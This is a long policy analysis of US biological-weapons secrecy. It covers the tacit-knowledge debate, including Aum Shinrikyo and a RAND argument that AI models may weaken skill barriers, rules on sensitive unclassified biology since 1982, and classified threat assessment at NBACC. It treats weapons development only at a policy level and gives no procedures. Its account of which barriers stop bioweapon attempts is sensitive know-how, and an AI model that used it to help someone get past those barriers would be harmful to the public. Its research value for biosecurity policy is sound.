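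The US government took up at least part of this argument. In August 2015, it submitted a paper on tacit knowledge and proliferation to a meeting of the treaty's members, according to a document list from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the US cited her research and Vogel's in the paper and urged governments to agree on what tacit knowledge means before assessing new technologies.

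Reviewers mostly admired her book but raised some serious objections. Hymans complained that she never clearly defined success. She calls South Africa's programme a failure, but it did make assassination weapons, which he thought was its main task. He also suggested that armies set themselves an unusually hard problem because they want predictable effects and safety for their own troops. A group that simply wants to kill many people may care about neither.

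Hymans pointed out that the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people years before the Soviet Union had, by the book's account, a finished anthrax weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the release was an accident involving a product still under development. That reply answers his point about what counts as a finished weapon, but not his concern that an organisation can kill many people with something well short of a military weapon.

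Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, questioned using the Soviet case to predict what genetic engineering could do for a weapons programme. The Soviet programme had so many other troubles that he wondered how it had produced anything useful. Its failure with engineered organisms might have been due more to Soviet management than to the technology. The sample also includes only five programmes and leaves out any that stayed secret.

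### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga school and became a doomsday cult under Shoko Asahara. In the 1990s it ran what Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered. The cult also made sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and used it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Most of what outsiders know about the cult's thinking comes from its own members. For *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) interviewed and corresponded with former leaders over several years, in a project that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led for the Center for a New American Security. They did not need classified programme files to learn how the group made decisions, but they relied on the memories of people who had taken part in serious crimes.

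The sarin attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study. The cult's repeated attempts at biological attacks failed. Its lead biologist had trained in a different branch of microbiology from the one the work required. Senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. The Japanese police pursued the cult laxly, but their occasional actions frightened its leaders into shelving the weapons work several times. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the cult lost tacit knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

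Danzig attributed the difference between biological and chemical weapons to skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, whereas a properly trained person making a chemical weapon can follow the recipe. That supports the tacit-knowledge argument, but the case doesn't separate the effect of skill from everything else that went wrong. Better instructions might have helped a biologist working outside his field, but they would not have helped with colleagues who lied to their leader or with the police.

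Failure did not deter the cult. Danzig found it "striking that they kept coming back to this", and he compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette. Most of them have hopeless ideas and little ability, but one may eventually have what it needs. An assessor who looked only at Aum's biological record would conclude that the group was incompetent, but it killed passengers on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon.

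Public talk about how easy these weapons are to make may have unwelcome effects. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, as saying that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern. Asahara speculated that American statements about how easy the weapons were to make were a trick to get terrorists to waste their time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to talk more about the difficulties. Montgomery wondered whether it might be better to let such groups waste their efforts. She answered that a group working in better conditions may succeed where another failed, and that US intelligence has too poor a record with biological weapons to know in advance which group it is dealing with.

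### The case against relying on tacit knowledge

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that flawed safety assessments of AI models rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier and create a false sense of security. Developers who assume that a novice will fail for lack of laboratory skill may see little harm in a model that gives good written guidance.

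The paper's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out a series of complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. It also considers earlier efforts to describe laboratory work with viruses in writing. From these cases it draws a list of what makes a goal-directed technical project succeed, and it argues that language models can describe those things. The paper also reports conversations with AI models, but these can show only what a model is able to explain, not what a listener could then do.

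The Norwegian case weakens the simplest version of the tacit-knowledge argument, which holds that practical skill can pass only from teacher to pupil. The man worked alone and succeeded, so some determined people can evidently learn enough by reading and practising. Brent and McKelvey are right that it is a mistake to treat a lack of formal training as proof of safety.

But the case is weak evidence about biology. Living organisms change and react to handling in ways that most chemicals do not, and both Danzig and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley consider this central to the difficulty. Aum is a better comparison because the same cult pursued both kinds of weapon under the same leader, with the same secrecy and access to money. Only its chemical weapons killed anyone. Different specialists worked on the two efforts, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives reason to doubt that success in chemistry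 predicts success in biology.

This one case also can't show how often such attempts succeed. Brent and McKelvey could study this man because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up. An explosive does its damage where its maker leaves it, so a bomb-maker's chemistry is little guide to how someone who has a biological agent could go on to harm large numbers of people. In biology, governments guard knowledge of that step most closely.

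The historical evidence on the other side is also limited, because the programmes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied mostly ran before the internet was widely available. Her first category of tacit knowledge covers what people could put into words but usually share only in person. A video or chatbot might now pass on some of it. Revill and Jefferson (2014) took a middle position well before chatbots were useful in a laboratory. They argued that information technology had already helped to erode parts of the tacit-knowledge barrier, but they also thought that discussions of weapons programmes often neglected tacit knowledge.

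More recent assessments are similarly divided. In an October update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* warned that skills that were once barriers to weapons development might spread more widely. It also cautioned that laboratory evaluations may miss the full complexity of developing a weapon, and called the evidence limited and contested. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. Trials that put novices in a laboratory with an AI system test part of this dispute directly, which neither the Norwegian nor the Soviet case can do.

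How hard it is to build a mass-casualty biological weapon depends a good deal on whether the work needs a team. Hymans called the lone terrorist building one in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". If he is right, a would-be attacker also has to recruit people, manage them and keep them quiet, and written guidance helps much less with those tasks. If one capable person could do it, many of the organisational failures in the historical record would not apply, because a person working alone has no rivals to hide results from and no superior to mislead. Old programme files may contain useful evidence on this question, but many are still closed.

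### What follows for an assessor

If skill is the main barrier, keeping documents secret protects less than it seems to, and an outside assessor loses relatively little by not seeing them. The people who knew how to use the old American files are now very old or dead. Someone who joined the programme at 25 in 1969 would be about 82 today. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that even a "sketchy picture" of a programme's knowledge, organisation and coordination would give better estimates than past ones based on materials. Outsiders can find out some of this, including who worked for a programme, whether its experts stayed and whether anyone could safely report bad news.

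If information is the main barrier, secrecy protects more and outsiders are missing more. Every leak or careless release would then matter, and an AI system that could work out the missing information would weaken the secrecy even without access to classified files.

For the large programmes of the last century, the evidence favours skill and organisation as the main obstacle. There is much less evidence about small groups with modern tools, so an assessor should be less confident that inexperience will stop one. Keeping the files closed makes sense in both cases because a release is so hard to undo. But closing a file until 2044 guarantees safety only if nobody can work out its contents before then.

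## Rules for biological information that is sensitive but not secret, 1982 to 2026

The US government cannot classify most published biology, though someone trying to work out what is in a closed weapons file would probably start there. Officials have argued since the early 1980s about whether to restrict some of it in other ways. The formal rule for university science, that the government either classifies a result or leaves it alone, has hardly changed since 1985. But agencies and Congress have added labels, licences and contract terms that restrict information without making it secret.

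### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

The rule came out of a dispute about how the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. In 1981 the presidents of five leading research universities wrote to three cabinet secretaries to warn against restricting "sensitive" but unclassified research, according to *Corson Report and NSDD 189*, a teaching page from the Federation of American Scientists. The National Academy of Sciences then formed a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the panel.

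The panel's report was the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It accepted that the Soviet Union was obtaining American technology, but the National Academies panel found that universities and open publication were the source of very little of it. The panel recommended no restrictions at all on university research unless the technology involved met four tests together:

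- it was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application;
- it had direct military uses, or had both civil and military uses and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term;
- the United States was the only source, or any other friendly source had controls that were just as secure.

These tests suited the threat from a rival state with its own weapons industry. Most biology would fail the last test because scientists in many countries publish it. None of the four tests addresses what a small group of terrorists could do with a paper. The Corson report is good evidence about how technology reached the Soviet Union in the 1970s, but it did not examine bioterrorism.

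A few technologies might meet all four tests and still not warrant classification. For these "gray areas" the panel proposed that researchers send each manuscript to the publisher and the funding agency at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not require them. Agencies would also have to keep a regular count of the restrictions they imposed.

President Ronald Reagan's administration chose a simpler rule with no grey area. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, agencies must use classification. They must decide whether to classify the results before awarding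 a grant, and must review their grants periodically afterwards. They may not restrict unclassified fundamental research or its publication, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

The directive protects less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Its definition of fundamental research excludes industrial development, design and production, so it gives little protection to publishing the production know-how that governments have guarded most closely. It binds federal agencies but sets no penalty for officials who ignore it. Its exception for statutes also leaves Congress free to restrict research by other means, as it did for dangerous pathogens after 2001.

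### Why biology has no equivalent of nuclear secrecy

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists working on fission, who stopped publishing before the United States entered the Second World War because they feared helping a German bomb project. Congress put secrecy into law in 1946, and information about atomic weapons has been "born classified" ever since, even in private hands. Breaking the law can bring imprisonment for "any term of years", a fine of $100,000, or both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls* (2004).

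Ordinary classification does not automatically cover private biology research because it rests on a presidential order that governs the executive branch's own information. An agency can classify research it has paid for, but it cannot classify a company's or charity's work unless it acquires some control over that work, for example through a contract.

People outside government come under the secrecy rules mainly by accepting access to secrets. The Department of Agriculture told staff with such access to submit for review anything they meant to publish that might draw on those secrets, including fiction. A scientist who has had access is therefore less free to write about biological weapons later than a colleague who never had it.

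Patent law provides one way around the ownership rule, because officials can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret even if the government has no stake in the invention. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce, and anyone who violates the order risks up to two years in prison. In fiscal year 2002 there were 4,792 secrecy orders in effect, but only 37 were for individual private inventors. Nobody has to apply for a patent before publishing a paper, so these orders do little to control the biology published in journals.

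Congress could try to extend the nuclear model to biology. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered a similar law for AI research, with the atomic energy law as the precedent. They concluded that it would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Their argument relies on constitutional protection for academic freedom, so it probably applies to biology too. A biological version would also have to be very narrow to avoid making a good deal of medicine secret.

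### What agencies restricted after 2001

The label "sensitive but unclassified" was in use long before the terrorist attacks of 2001. A 1977 presidential directive protected unclassified communications that might help an adversary. In 1986 John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, widened the idea to cover almost any government interest, including economic and agricultural information. The White House withdrew his policy the next year after heavy criticism, but the Energy Department was still using its definition in 2004. Navy guidance from the 1990s went further, stating that "all business conducted within the federal government is sensitive but unclassified."

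After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, officials applied these ideas to biology. In December 2001 the health secretary gained the power to classify documents, but the department used it sparingly. In 2003 President George W. Bush amended the classification order to state that scientific matters relating to national security include defence against transnational terrorism.

A White House memo of 19 March 2002 had a broader effect. In it Andrew Card, the chief of staff, told agencies to review how they protected information on weapons of mass destruction and other sensitive papers about homeland security, and to report back within 90 days. The accompanying guidance covered documents the government had never classified and documents it had declassified. Officials were to classify whatever qualified and consider withholding other sensitive papers under the exemptions in the Freedom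 of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. They also had to weigh the benefits of open scientific exchange in each case. The guidance did not define "sensitive but unclassified".

The Defense Department reportedly removed more than 6,000 documents in response, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took material off their websites. The Congressional Research Service gave no breakdown by subject, so it is unclear how much of the removed material concerned biology.

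Withdrawing a document does not recover the copies already in circulation. When the Transportation Security Administration tried to remove published congressional testimony about an airport, the testimony reportedly disappeared from some sources but remained in others. A historian who copied a declassified report in 2000 could keep using it even if a colleague who requested the same report in 2003 was refused.

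Congress instead restricted access to "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins on a government list. Laboratories that shipped these agents already had to register. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended registration to laboratories and people that only possessed or used them, required background checks, and barred some people, including certain foreign nationals, from access. Unlike classification, these rules apply equally to privately funded scientists. One estimate put the cost of compliance at $700,000 per laboratory.

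The 2002 law also bars federal agencies from releasing, under the Freedom of Information Act, registration records that would identify which laboratory holds which agent. This restriction applies to the agencies' files, so scientists at these laboratories can still publish their research, and outside assessors can read it.

### Export licences and the exemption for published work

Export controls also apply to private research. The Commerce Department licenses exports of goods and technical information with both civil and military uses, and the State Department does the same for weapons. Telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States. Violations can lead to prosecution and large fines. In the 1980s the Defense Department had papers removed from a scientific convention because foreigners without licences would attend.

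Most university biology is exempt from these rules as fundamental research. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), the exemption currently covers civil and military technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, provided they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

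Under the proviso, research may no longer count as fundamental if a university lets a sponsor vet its papers before publication. In a controlled field, the university might then need a licence before its foreign students could take part. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2006 that, after 2001, two university associations had documented 103 prepublication clauses that sponsors presented to 20 universities within six months. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused contracts with such clauses. The White House science adviser, John Marburger, said the Defense Department's use of them was consistent with earlier policy.

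Under the exemption, a scientist may publish a finding worldwide without a licence but may need one to share controlled details privately with a single foreign visitor. This makes more sense as a way to keep the government from licensing publication than as a way to keep knowledge from enemies. Other countries have drawn the line elsewhere. The Netherlands, for example, required an export licence for a paper on H5N1 influenza in 2012.

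American courts have not settled how far export rules can restrict publication. In the 1990s a researcher named Bernstein sued over the licence he needed to publish an encryption program. A district court agreed that software could be protected speech, but the case ended before it reached the Supreme Court, according to Mark and Scher.

### One system for unclassified information

A presidential order created the Controlled Unclassified Information programme on 4 November 2010. Thirteen years earlier, a federal commission had counted at least 52 different markings on unclassified documents. Under § 2002.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the programme covers unclassified information that needs protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, so an official's feeling that a document is sensitive should no longer be enough to restrict it.

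The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) issued the latest guidance on 2 September 2026. Every agency must state the date or event that will end control of a document, run a process for challenging the label, and inspect its own programme at least once a year. The guidance binds members of the public only where a law, regulation or contract applies it to them. A university scientist will usually meet these rules through a contract, which must state what the controlled information is, how to challenge the label and what the penalties are.

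| Restriction | Who decides | Whom it binds | Penalty | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health department's power to classify (2001) | Health secretary, up to Secret | Officials, contractors and others with access | Discipline, loss of access or prosecution | Holders can object internally; outsiders can request declassification |
| White House memo and withdrawals (2002) | Each agency | Federal agencies | None in common; agencies set their own | A Freedom of Information request, then a lawsuit |
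| Select agent laws (2001 and 2002) | Congress; health and agriculture departments keep the lists | Laboratories and staff, public or private; agencies holding their records | Civil and criminal penalties | Departmental review of a refused registration; little recourse against the disclosure limits |
| Export controls | Commerce and State Departments | Anyone who exports controlled goods or information | Prosecution and large fines | Claim the research exemption, appeal to the department, or sue |
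| Controlled Unclassified Information (2010) | Agencies, on the basis of a law, regulation or policy | Agencies; others mainly through contracts | Set by the law behind each category; discipline for staff | Holders use the agency's process; outsiders file a Freedom of Information request |

The change has been slow. According to *Transitioning from OUO to CUI Requirements*, a document from the Energy Department contractor UCOR, the company set 1 September 2026 as the date for moving from the old "Official Use Only" marking to the new system, almost sixteen years after the order.

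### Complaints, and what officials say in reply

Before the 2010 order, critics mainly complained that nobody could say what the label meant. The State Department tied it to information exempt from release under the Freedom of Information and Privacy Acts, while the Energy Department included anything whose disclosure could harm "governmental interests". In 2004 the Congressional Research Service still listed an appeals process and standard penalties among the things Congress might want to create.

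The presidents of the National Academies wanted the government to rely on classification rather than create a vaguer category for research. They argued that unclear limits on what scientists could publish would make them less creative and the country less secure. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had advised staff to think about what might help an adversary before putting anything online. One critic replied that "practically anything could be of use to an adversary in some conceivable scenario."

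The State Department had a reasonable purpose when it adopted the label in 1995. It told embassies that the label was meant to keep classified material to a minimum and let them share sensitive information with local staff. A middle tier can also let a city health official without a clearance see sensitive information. Classification works poorly at universities because many of them refuse secret work, and Duke University bans it outright.

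This defence works better for the government's own plans than for scientists' papers. An agency must be able to send an emergency plan to a hospital without publishing it, but a research paper has to be open to any scientist who might find a mistake in it. A vague label makes that harder without the safeguards of formal classification.

The practical effect of the post-2001 changes is uncertain. In October 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to defend agencies that withheld records on a "sound legal basis", a test easier to meet than the previous one of foreseeable harm. A House committee rejected his standard. The National Security Archive found that most of the 35 agencies it examined had made no significant changes because of Ashcroft's standard, although some thought Card's memo had affected them more. Neither finding covers the contract clauses that worried universities.

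In its formal policy, at least, the Defense Department repeatedly sided with the universities. In early 2002 it drafted a rule that would have made researchers seek approval before publishing or discussing any unclassified work it sponsored, but withdrew the draft after academics objected. According to FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, John Young, an under secretary of defense, ordered the military services on 26 June 2008 not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless they were classified or another law or order required it. In an article that July, Jacques Gansler, who had once held a similar post, and Alice Gast complained that a "growing number" of projects were being treated as sensitive but unclassified.

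Ashton Carter, another under secretary, issued almost the same instruction in a memo on 24 May 2010. He called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research and told managers not to set up unclassified awards in ways that would bring them under export controls. Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, could not tell what had prompted the memo. Some contract officers were probably still adding restrictions, since senior officials rarely repeat an order that everyone is following.

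### The position in late 2026

The 1985 directive is still in force. The Defense Department reaffirmed it again in guidance released in August 2025, according to COGR (2025), an association of research institutions. Under that guidance, officials should presume that the department's basic research and applied research on university campuses are fundamental research unless a specific rule requires controls.

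COGR worries that new security rules will blur the line anyway. Since November 2025, defence contracts have been able to require anyone handling Controlled Unclassified Information to have certified computer security, and the second of the three levels involves 110 controls. A contract officer who applies the label too freely could make an ordinary project expensive for a university to accept. The National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) reports many further proposals on safeguarding government information in the three months to July 2026.

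Many of the newer restrictions concern people and partners, especially in China, rather than the content of papers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has barred members of certain foreign talent programmes from senior roles on its grants since September 2025. In August 2026 the White House published a strategy that updated the technology list used in export controls, and the Pentagon gave 30 universities until the end of the month to investigate their ties with China, Russia and Iran. The science policy newsletter AIP's FYI reported both August measures in *The Week of Aug 24, 2026*. A biologist may therefore be unable to work with a particular colleague on research that could be freely published.

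Biology also has its own rules, including a July 2026 policy on the riskiest pathogen research. A draft NIH biosafety policy, open for comment until 19 October, would cover work with biohazards at any institution that takes NIH money, even if someone else pays for the experiment. This would give the government influence over some privately funded research that it cannot classify.

The NIH draft would also make some information more public. Institutions would have to report laboratory incidents, and the researchers' identities would appear online. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that scientists might stop reporting incidents for fear of harassment. If she is right, the public and the government could end up knowing less about laboratory accidents.

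## Classified threat assessment after the 2001 anthrax letters

For about thirty years after Nixon ended the weapons programme, most American biodefence research was open. The Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick worked mainly on vaccines and treatments, hosted foreign scientists and ran trials with other countries. In 1989 the Army described all work under its biological defence programme as unclassified, although the intelligence analyses behind it were secret and officials could still classify results that affected national security. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, a University of Maryland working paper (Okutani, 2007), reports that the institute's publications rose from a few dozen around 1970 to about 100 a year in the 1980s.

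In the late 1990s parts of the government began to do threat characterization in secret. The public learned of it on 4 September 2001, when The New York Times described three projects:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.
- Battelle, a research contractor working for the CIA, built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb.
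- The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, built a small production plant from commercially available parts, to see whether others could do the same.

Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that the plant made only harmless substitutes for biological agents and that the Pentagon had not yet started on the anthrax strain. Intelligence officials said the model bomb had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon. The White House acknowledged the research on the day of the story and called it purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001).

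Accounts differ on how much Congress knew. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the work had gone through "the appropriate congressional briefings". But Tucker wrote in *Biological Threat Assessment* (October 2004) that nobody had told Congress about the change in policy, and that some secret projects under President Clinton went ahead without the full knowledge of his National Security Council staff. Both accounts could be true if officials briefed a few members on particular projects but didn't mention that the old policy of openness had lapsed.

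The September 11 attacks came a week after the newspaper's story. In the following weeks someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The federal government was spending $414 million a year on civilian biodefence at the time of the attacks, and President George W. Bush asked for about $7.6 billion for fiscal year 2005. Some of the new money went to a laboratory for the kind of work that the newspaper had exposed.

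### A laboratory built to hold secrets

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) presented its plan for the new laboratory, NBACC, in 2003. Officials told Congress that year that NBACC would have four component centres, then told it three in 2004 and two in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007).

One of the two surviving centres does threat characterization. The other does forensics, examining material from a suspected attack to work out where it came from and who might have made it. It works for the FBI and other investigators, and its results may be used as evidence in court. Threat characterization results go mostly to other parts of the government.

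Construction of the building began at Fort Detrick in June 2006, at an estimated cost of $141 million. The government owns the building, and a contractor runs it and employs the scientists. That December, DHS gave the contract to a subsidiary of Battelle, the company that had built the model bomb for the CIA.

DHS had the laboratory designed so that the whole building could qualify as a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a place secure enough to handle the most closely held intelligence. It expected an eventual staff of 120, more than 95 per cent of whom would need a Top Secret clearance with access to such intelligence. In December 2020 the department's web page *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* listed more than 150 staff. According to the page, the laboratory was one of seven in the country able to work at the highest level of biological containment, and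 it had supported more than 100 federal cases.

### How much of the work is secret

A detailed slide presentation from February 2004 described NBACC research into almost every stage of a weapons programme. Okutani reports that the planners originally meant all of this research to be classified.

This had changed by 2007. After interviewing a DHS official that May, Okutani wrote that "the vast majority of work is not classified". A few projects were classified from the start because they drew on intelligence, and officials could classify others later if the results revealed a serious vulnerability. In July 2007 the Congressional Research Service was more cautious, expecting the balance between classified and unclassified work to shift with the government's needs.

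Gerald Epstein, a security specialist at a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee that classified research was "a much smaller portion" of US biodefence than many people might suspect. He also expected DHS's classified work to be among the most controversial parts of the programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He spoke of that work as still to come, so his testimony about NBACC is a forecast.

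DHS's 2020 page gave no breakdown. It listed three published papers, all on how the virus that causes COVID-19 survives in air or on surfaces. The closest thing to an official figure is therefore still the unnamed official's remark to Okutani, which is nearly twenty years old.

Unclassified work may also go unpublished. GAO's *Biodefense* (2017), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that NBACC was planning an electronic library for its scientific products with three levels of access: Top Secret, Secret, and "Unclassified/For Official Use Only". The lowest level combines papers that anyone may read with papers that an agency can withhold. Even if most of NBACC's work is unclassified, an outside assessor might never see much of it.

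The amount of research, classified or not, is modest. Okutani reported 35 to 50 projects under way in a typical year, some of them in other laboratories. NBACC's 2016 plan listed seven threat characterization studies and a budget of about $8 million for such work. Even seven studies can matter a great deal if they establish how dangerous an agent would be as a weapon, and few laboratories outside government could repeat them.

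### How a result becomes a policy

A presidential directive of 28 April 2004 required regular assessments of the biological weapons threat, as the National Research Council's *Methodological Improvements to the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Agent Risk Analysis* (2007) explained. DHS responded with the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a classified computer model that ranks biological agents by the risk that terrorists might use them. It doesn't cover attacks by states, which the Defense Intelligence Agency assesses in a separate report on foreign weapons programmes.

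The model multiplies the likelihood of an attack by the harm it would do. For example, an attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and an expected toll of 5,000 casualties counts for five casualties a year, the same as one with a 1 in 10 chance and an expected toll of 50. Analysts calculate the likelihood by breaking an attack into the decisions and actions it would require and estimating a probability for each.

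Results then move through the government in a loop:

1. DHS runs the model and ranks the agents. The first assessment, delivered to the White House on 31 January 2006, covered 28 of them. About six reportedly stood out as much more worrying than the rest.
2. Officials look for gaps, meaning facts about an agent that are poorly known and that would change the estimate of harm a lot. They found 22 priority gaps in the 2010 assessment and expected to need six to ten years to close them.
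3. NBACC writes a yearly research plan for some of these gaps. Other departments and intelligence agencies comment on it, and DHS checks it against the Biological Weapons Convention.
4. The results go back into the model. Between the 2010 assessment and GAO's review, NBACC's research changed 62 data points on eight agents.
5. DHS decides which agents are a threat to national security and estimates how many people a given attack would expose. The health department then calculates how many would fall ill or die with and without treatment, and uses the answer to help decide which medicines and vaccines to develop and buy.

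The second step makes sensible use of a small budget, since a fact that would not change the ranking isn't worth an expensive experiment. It also means that the laboratory's most useful results are, by design, the ones outsiders lack. Earlier models often had to use data from harmless or unrelated organisms because so little research existed on the real agents. Someone using only open papers to estimate the harm from an AI-assisted attack may have to do the same.

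The directive called for an assessment every two years, but after 2010 DHS issued only limited reports until the next full version in May 2017. Some research has also started outside the assessment cycle. The health department began its own biodefence research programme in 2002, four years before DHS had a ranking to guide it. NBACC also takes urgent requests. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, for example, it studied how long the virus lasted on surfaces and how well common disinfectants worked.

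The final step has since come to cover a wider range of threats. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) Multiyear Budget* (2026), a plan from the health department's preparedness office, includes accidents and a broader set of natural diseases as well as known terrorist threats. A ranking of terrorist weapons presumably now matters less to the case for any one medicine.

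### The National Research Council's objections

In 2006 DHS asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to review the department's first bioterrorism risk assessment. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had "corrupted results". It also found that the probability models were needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the data could support.

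The council also questioned how the model represented terrorists. Engineers developed this kind of risk assessment for machinery, whose parts fail at measurable rates. But a terrorist can see the defences and choose a different attack. If a government stockpiles a treatment for one disease, an attacker may switch to another, so the probability of each attack depends on the decisions that the model is supposed to guide.

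DHS did not accept all of this. The council had sent it a draft for security review in January 2008, and DHS (2008) wrote a technical reply. The attachments included a letter of 21 May to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about a recommendation that the committee had partly relied on in concluding that the government should discard the 2006 assessment. DHS also attached a poll of risk specialists and a review of earlier work using probability models for terrorism, evidently to show that the method was respectable. Another attachment was named "AllegedMathematicalErrors". In public DHS was more polite and promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", which left it to decide which recommendations qualified.

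By 2017, officials had told GAO that they acted on 12 of the council's 13 recommendations. The new version included models of how an adversary chooses among targets and agents. DHS declined to drop its probability distributions for the outcomes of attacks. GAO did not check whether the changes fixed the problems.

The 2017 model was also much bigger. It predicted the effects of over 600,000 scenarios, calculating each one 10,000 times to allow for variation. But its estimates of terrorist behaviour came partly from a voluntary survey answered by 15 experts, and NBACC officials wanted more to take part. Repeating the calculations shows how much the results change when the inputs vary within their assumed range, but it doesn't test whether the experts were right about what terrorists want.

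The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) objected that assessments of bioterrorism usually paid little attention to what adversaries could do or intended to do. DHS's version did use intelligence on terrorists, but the Center said that ranking biological agents against each other gave "no indication about how concerned we should be" about bioterrorism compared with other dangers. The top-ranked agent can still be a very unlikely weapon. Okutani pointed out that DHS had not tested the model on past cases such as Aum Shinrikyo, whose repeated failures with biological weapons would have been a useful check.

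DHS ran the 2006 model once with the intelligence and once without it, assuming in the second run that terrorists could get every agent. This was a reasonable precaution against bad sources, which had contributed to the errors in the 2002 Iraq estimate.

The episode is a good reason not to assume that a classified estimate is better than an open one. The 2006 assessment had access to intelligence and unpublished data that no outsider could match, yet outside reviewers still found errors in it. They could do so only because DHS gave them access, and their job was to review the method, not the findings. A published model would have had many more readers looking for mistakes. In December 2007, Okutani guessed that the assessment was "likely to be sound, but perhaps not optimal", a more favorable judgment than the council's the next year.

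### The treaty objection

The Biological Weapons Convention's exception for peaceful purposes covers biological agents, but not weapons or delivery equipment. Several international lawyers therefore argued that the CIA's model bomb broke the treaty, whatever the agency wanted it for. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the White House's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

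The government answered that all three projects were defensive and that its lawyers had reviewed them. The missing fuse supports this defense a little, since a bomb that can't go off is arguably not a weapon. But the critics have the stronger argument about the bomb, because the treaty's text makes no exception for bombs built with good intentions. Their argument is weaker for the anthrax strain and the production plant, where the treaty does consider purpose, and testing a vaccine is obviously defensive.

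Beyond the legal question, Tucker, who made the fullest case against this research, described a "security dilemma", in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. A foreign government may know that the United States is studying biological weapons without knowing why. A cautious government will judge by what American laboratories can do, and perhaps start similar work of its own. Secrecy makes this worse. The United States had also left the three projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members exchange to reassure each other. Tucker thought that if Iran had done the same things in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of a violation.

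A European official made a similar point to Brugger in 2001, that other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own work as biodefence. But European governments stayed publicly silent. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought marginal violations rarely become big issues unless some country has other reasons to pursue them.

The longer-term prediction is harder to test, because a state that reacted by starting a secret programme would be unlikely to announce it. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) concluded that American threat assessment projects made biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against causing disease deliberately. The Soviets believed that the United States had never really given up its biological weapons, and US deception may have strengthened that belief.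 This partial precedent shows that misreading can happen, but not how often honest but secret defensive work causes it.

Tucker also worried about theft by insiders. Laboratory security keeps out intruders, but staff can carry out a small vial, and background checks failed to catch spies inside the CIA and the FBI. Every new project also trains more people in sensitive skills. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier to making a weapon, as much of the historical evidence suggests, those people may be a greater risk than the classified reports they write.

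Analysts can also come to fear threats they have only imagined. American and British planners in the Second World War had little intelligence on German biological weapons, so they assumed that Germany had already done whatever they could think of. Germany turned out to have no such programme, but by then the United States had spent over $44 million on its own. Okutani feared that DHS could repeat the mistake by studying threats because they were scientifically possible, and so invent something that no terrorist had thought of.

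### The government's answer, and who checks the work

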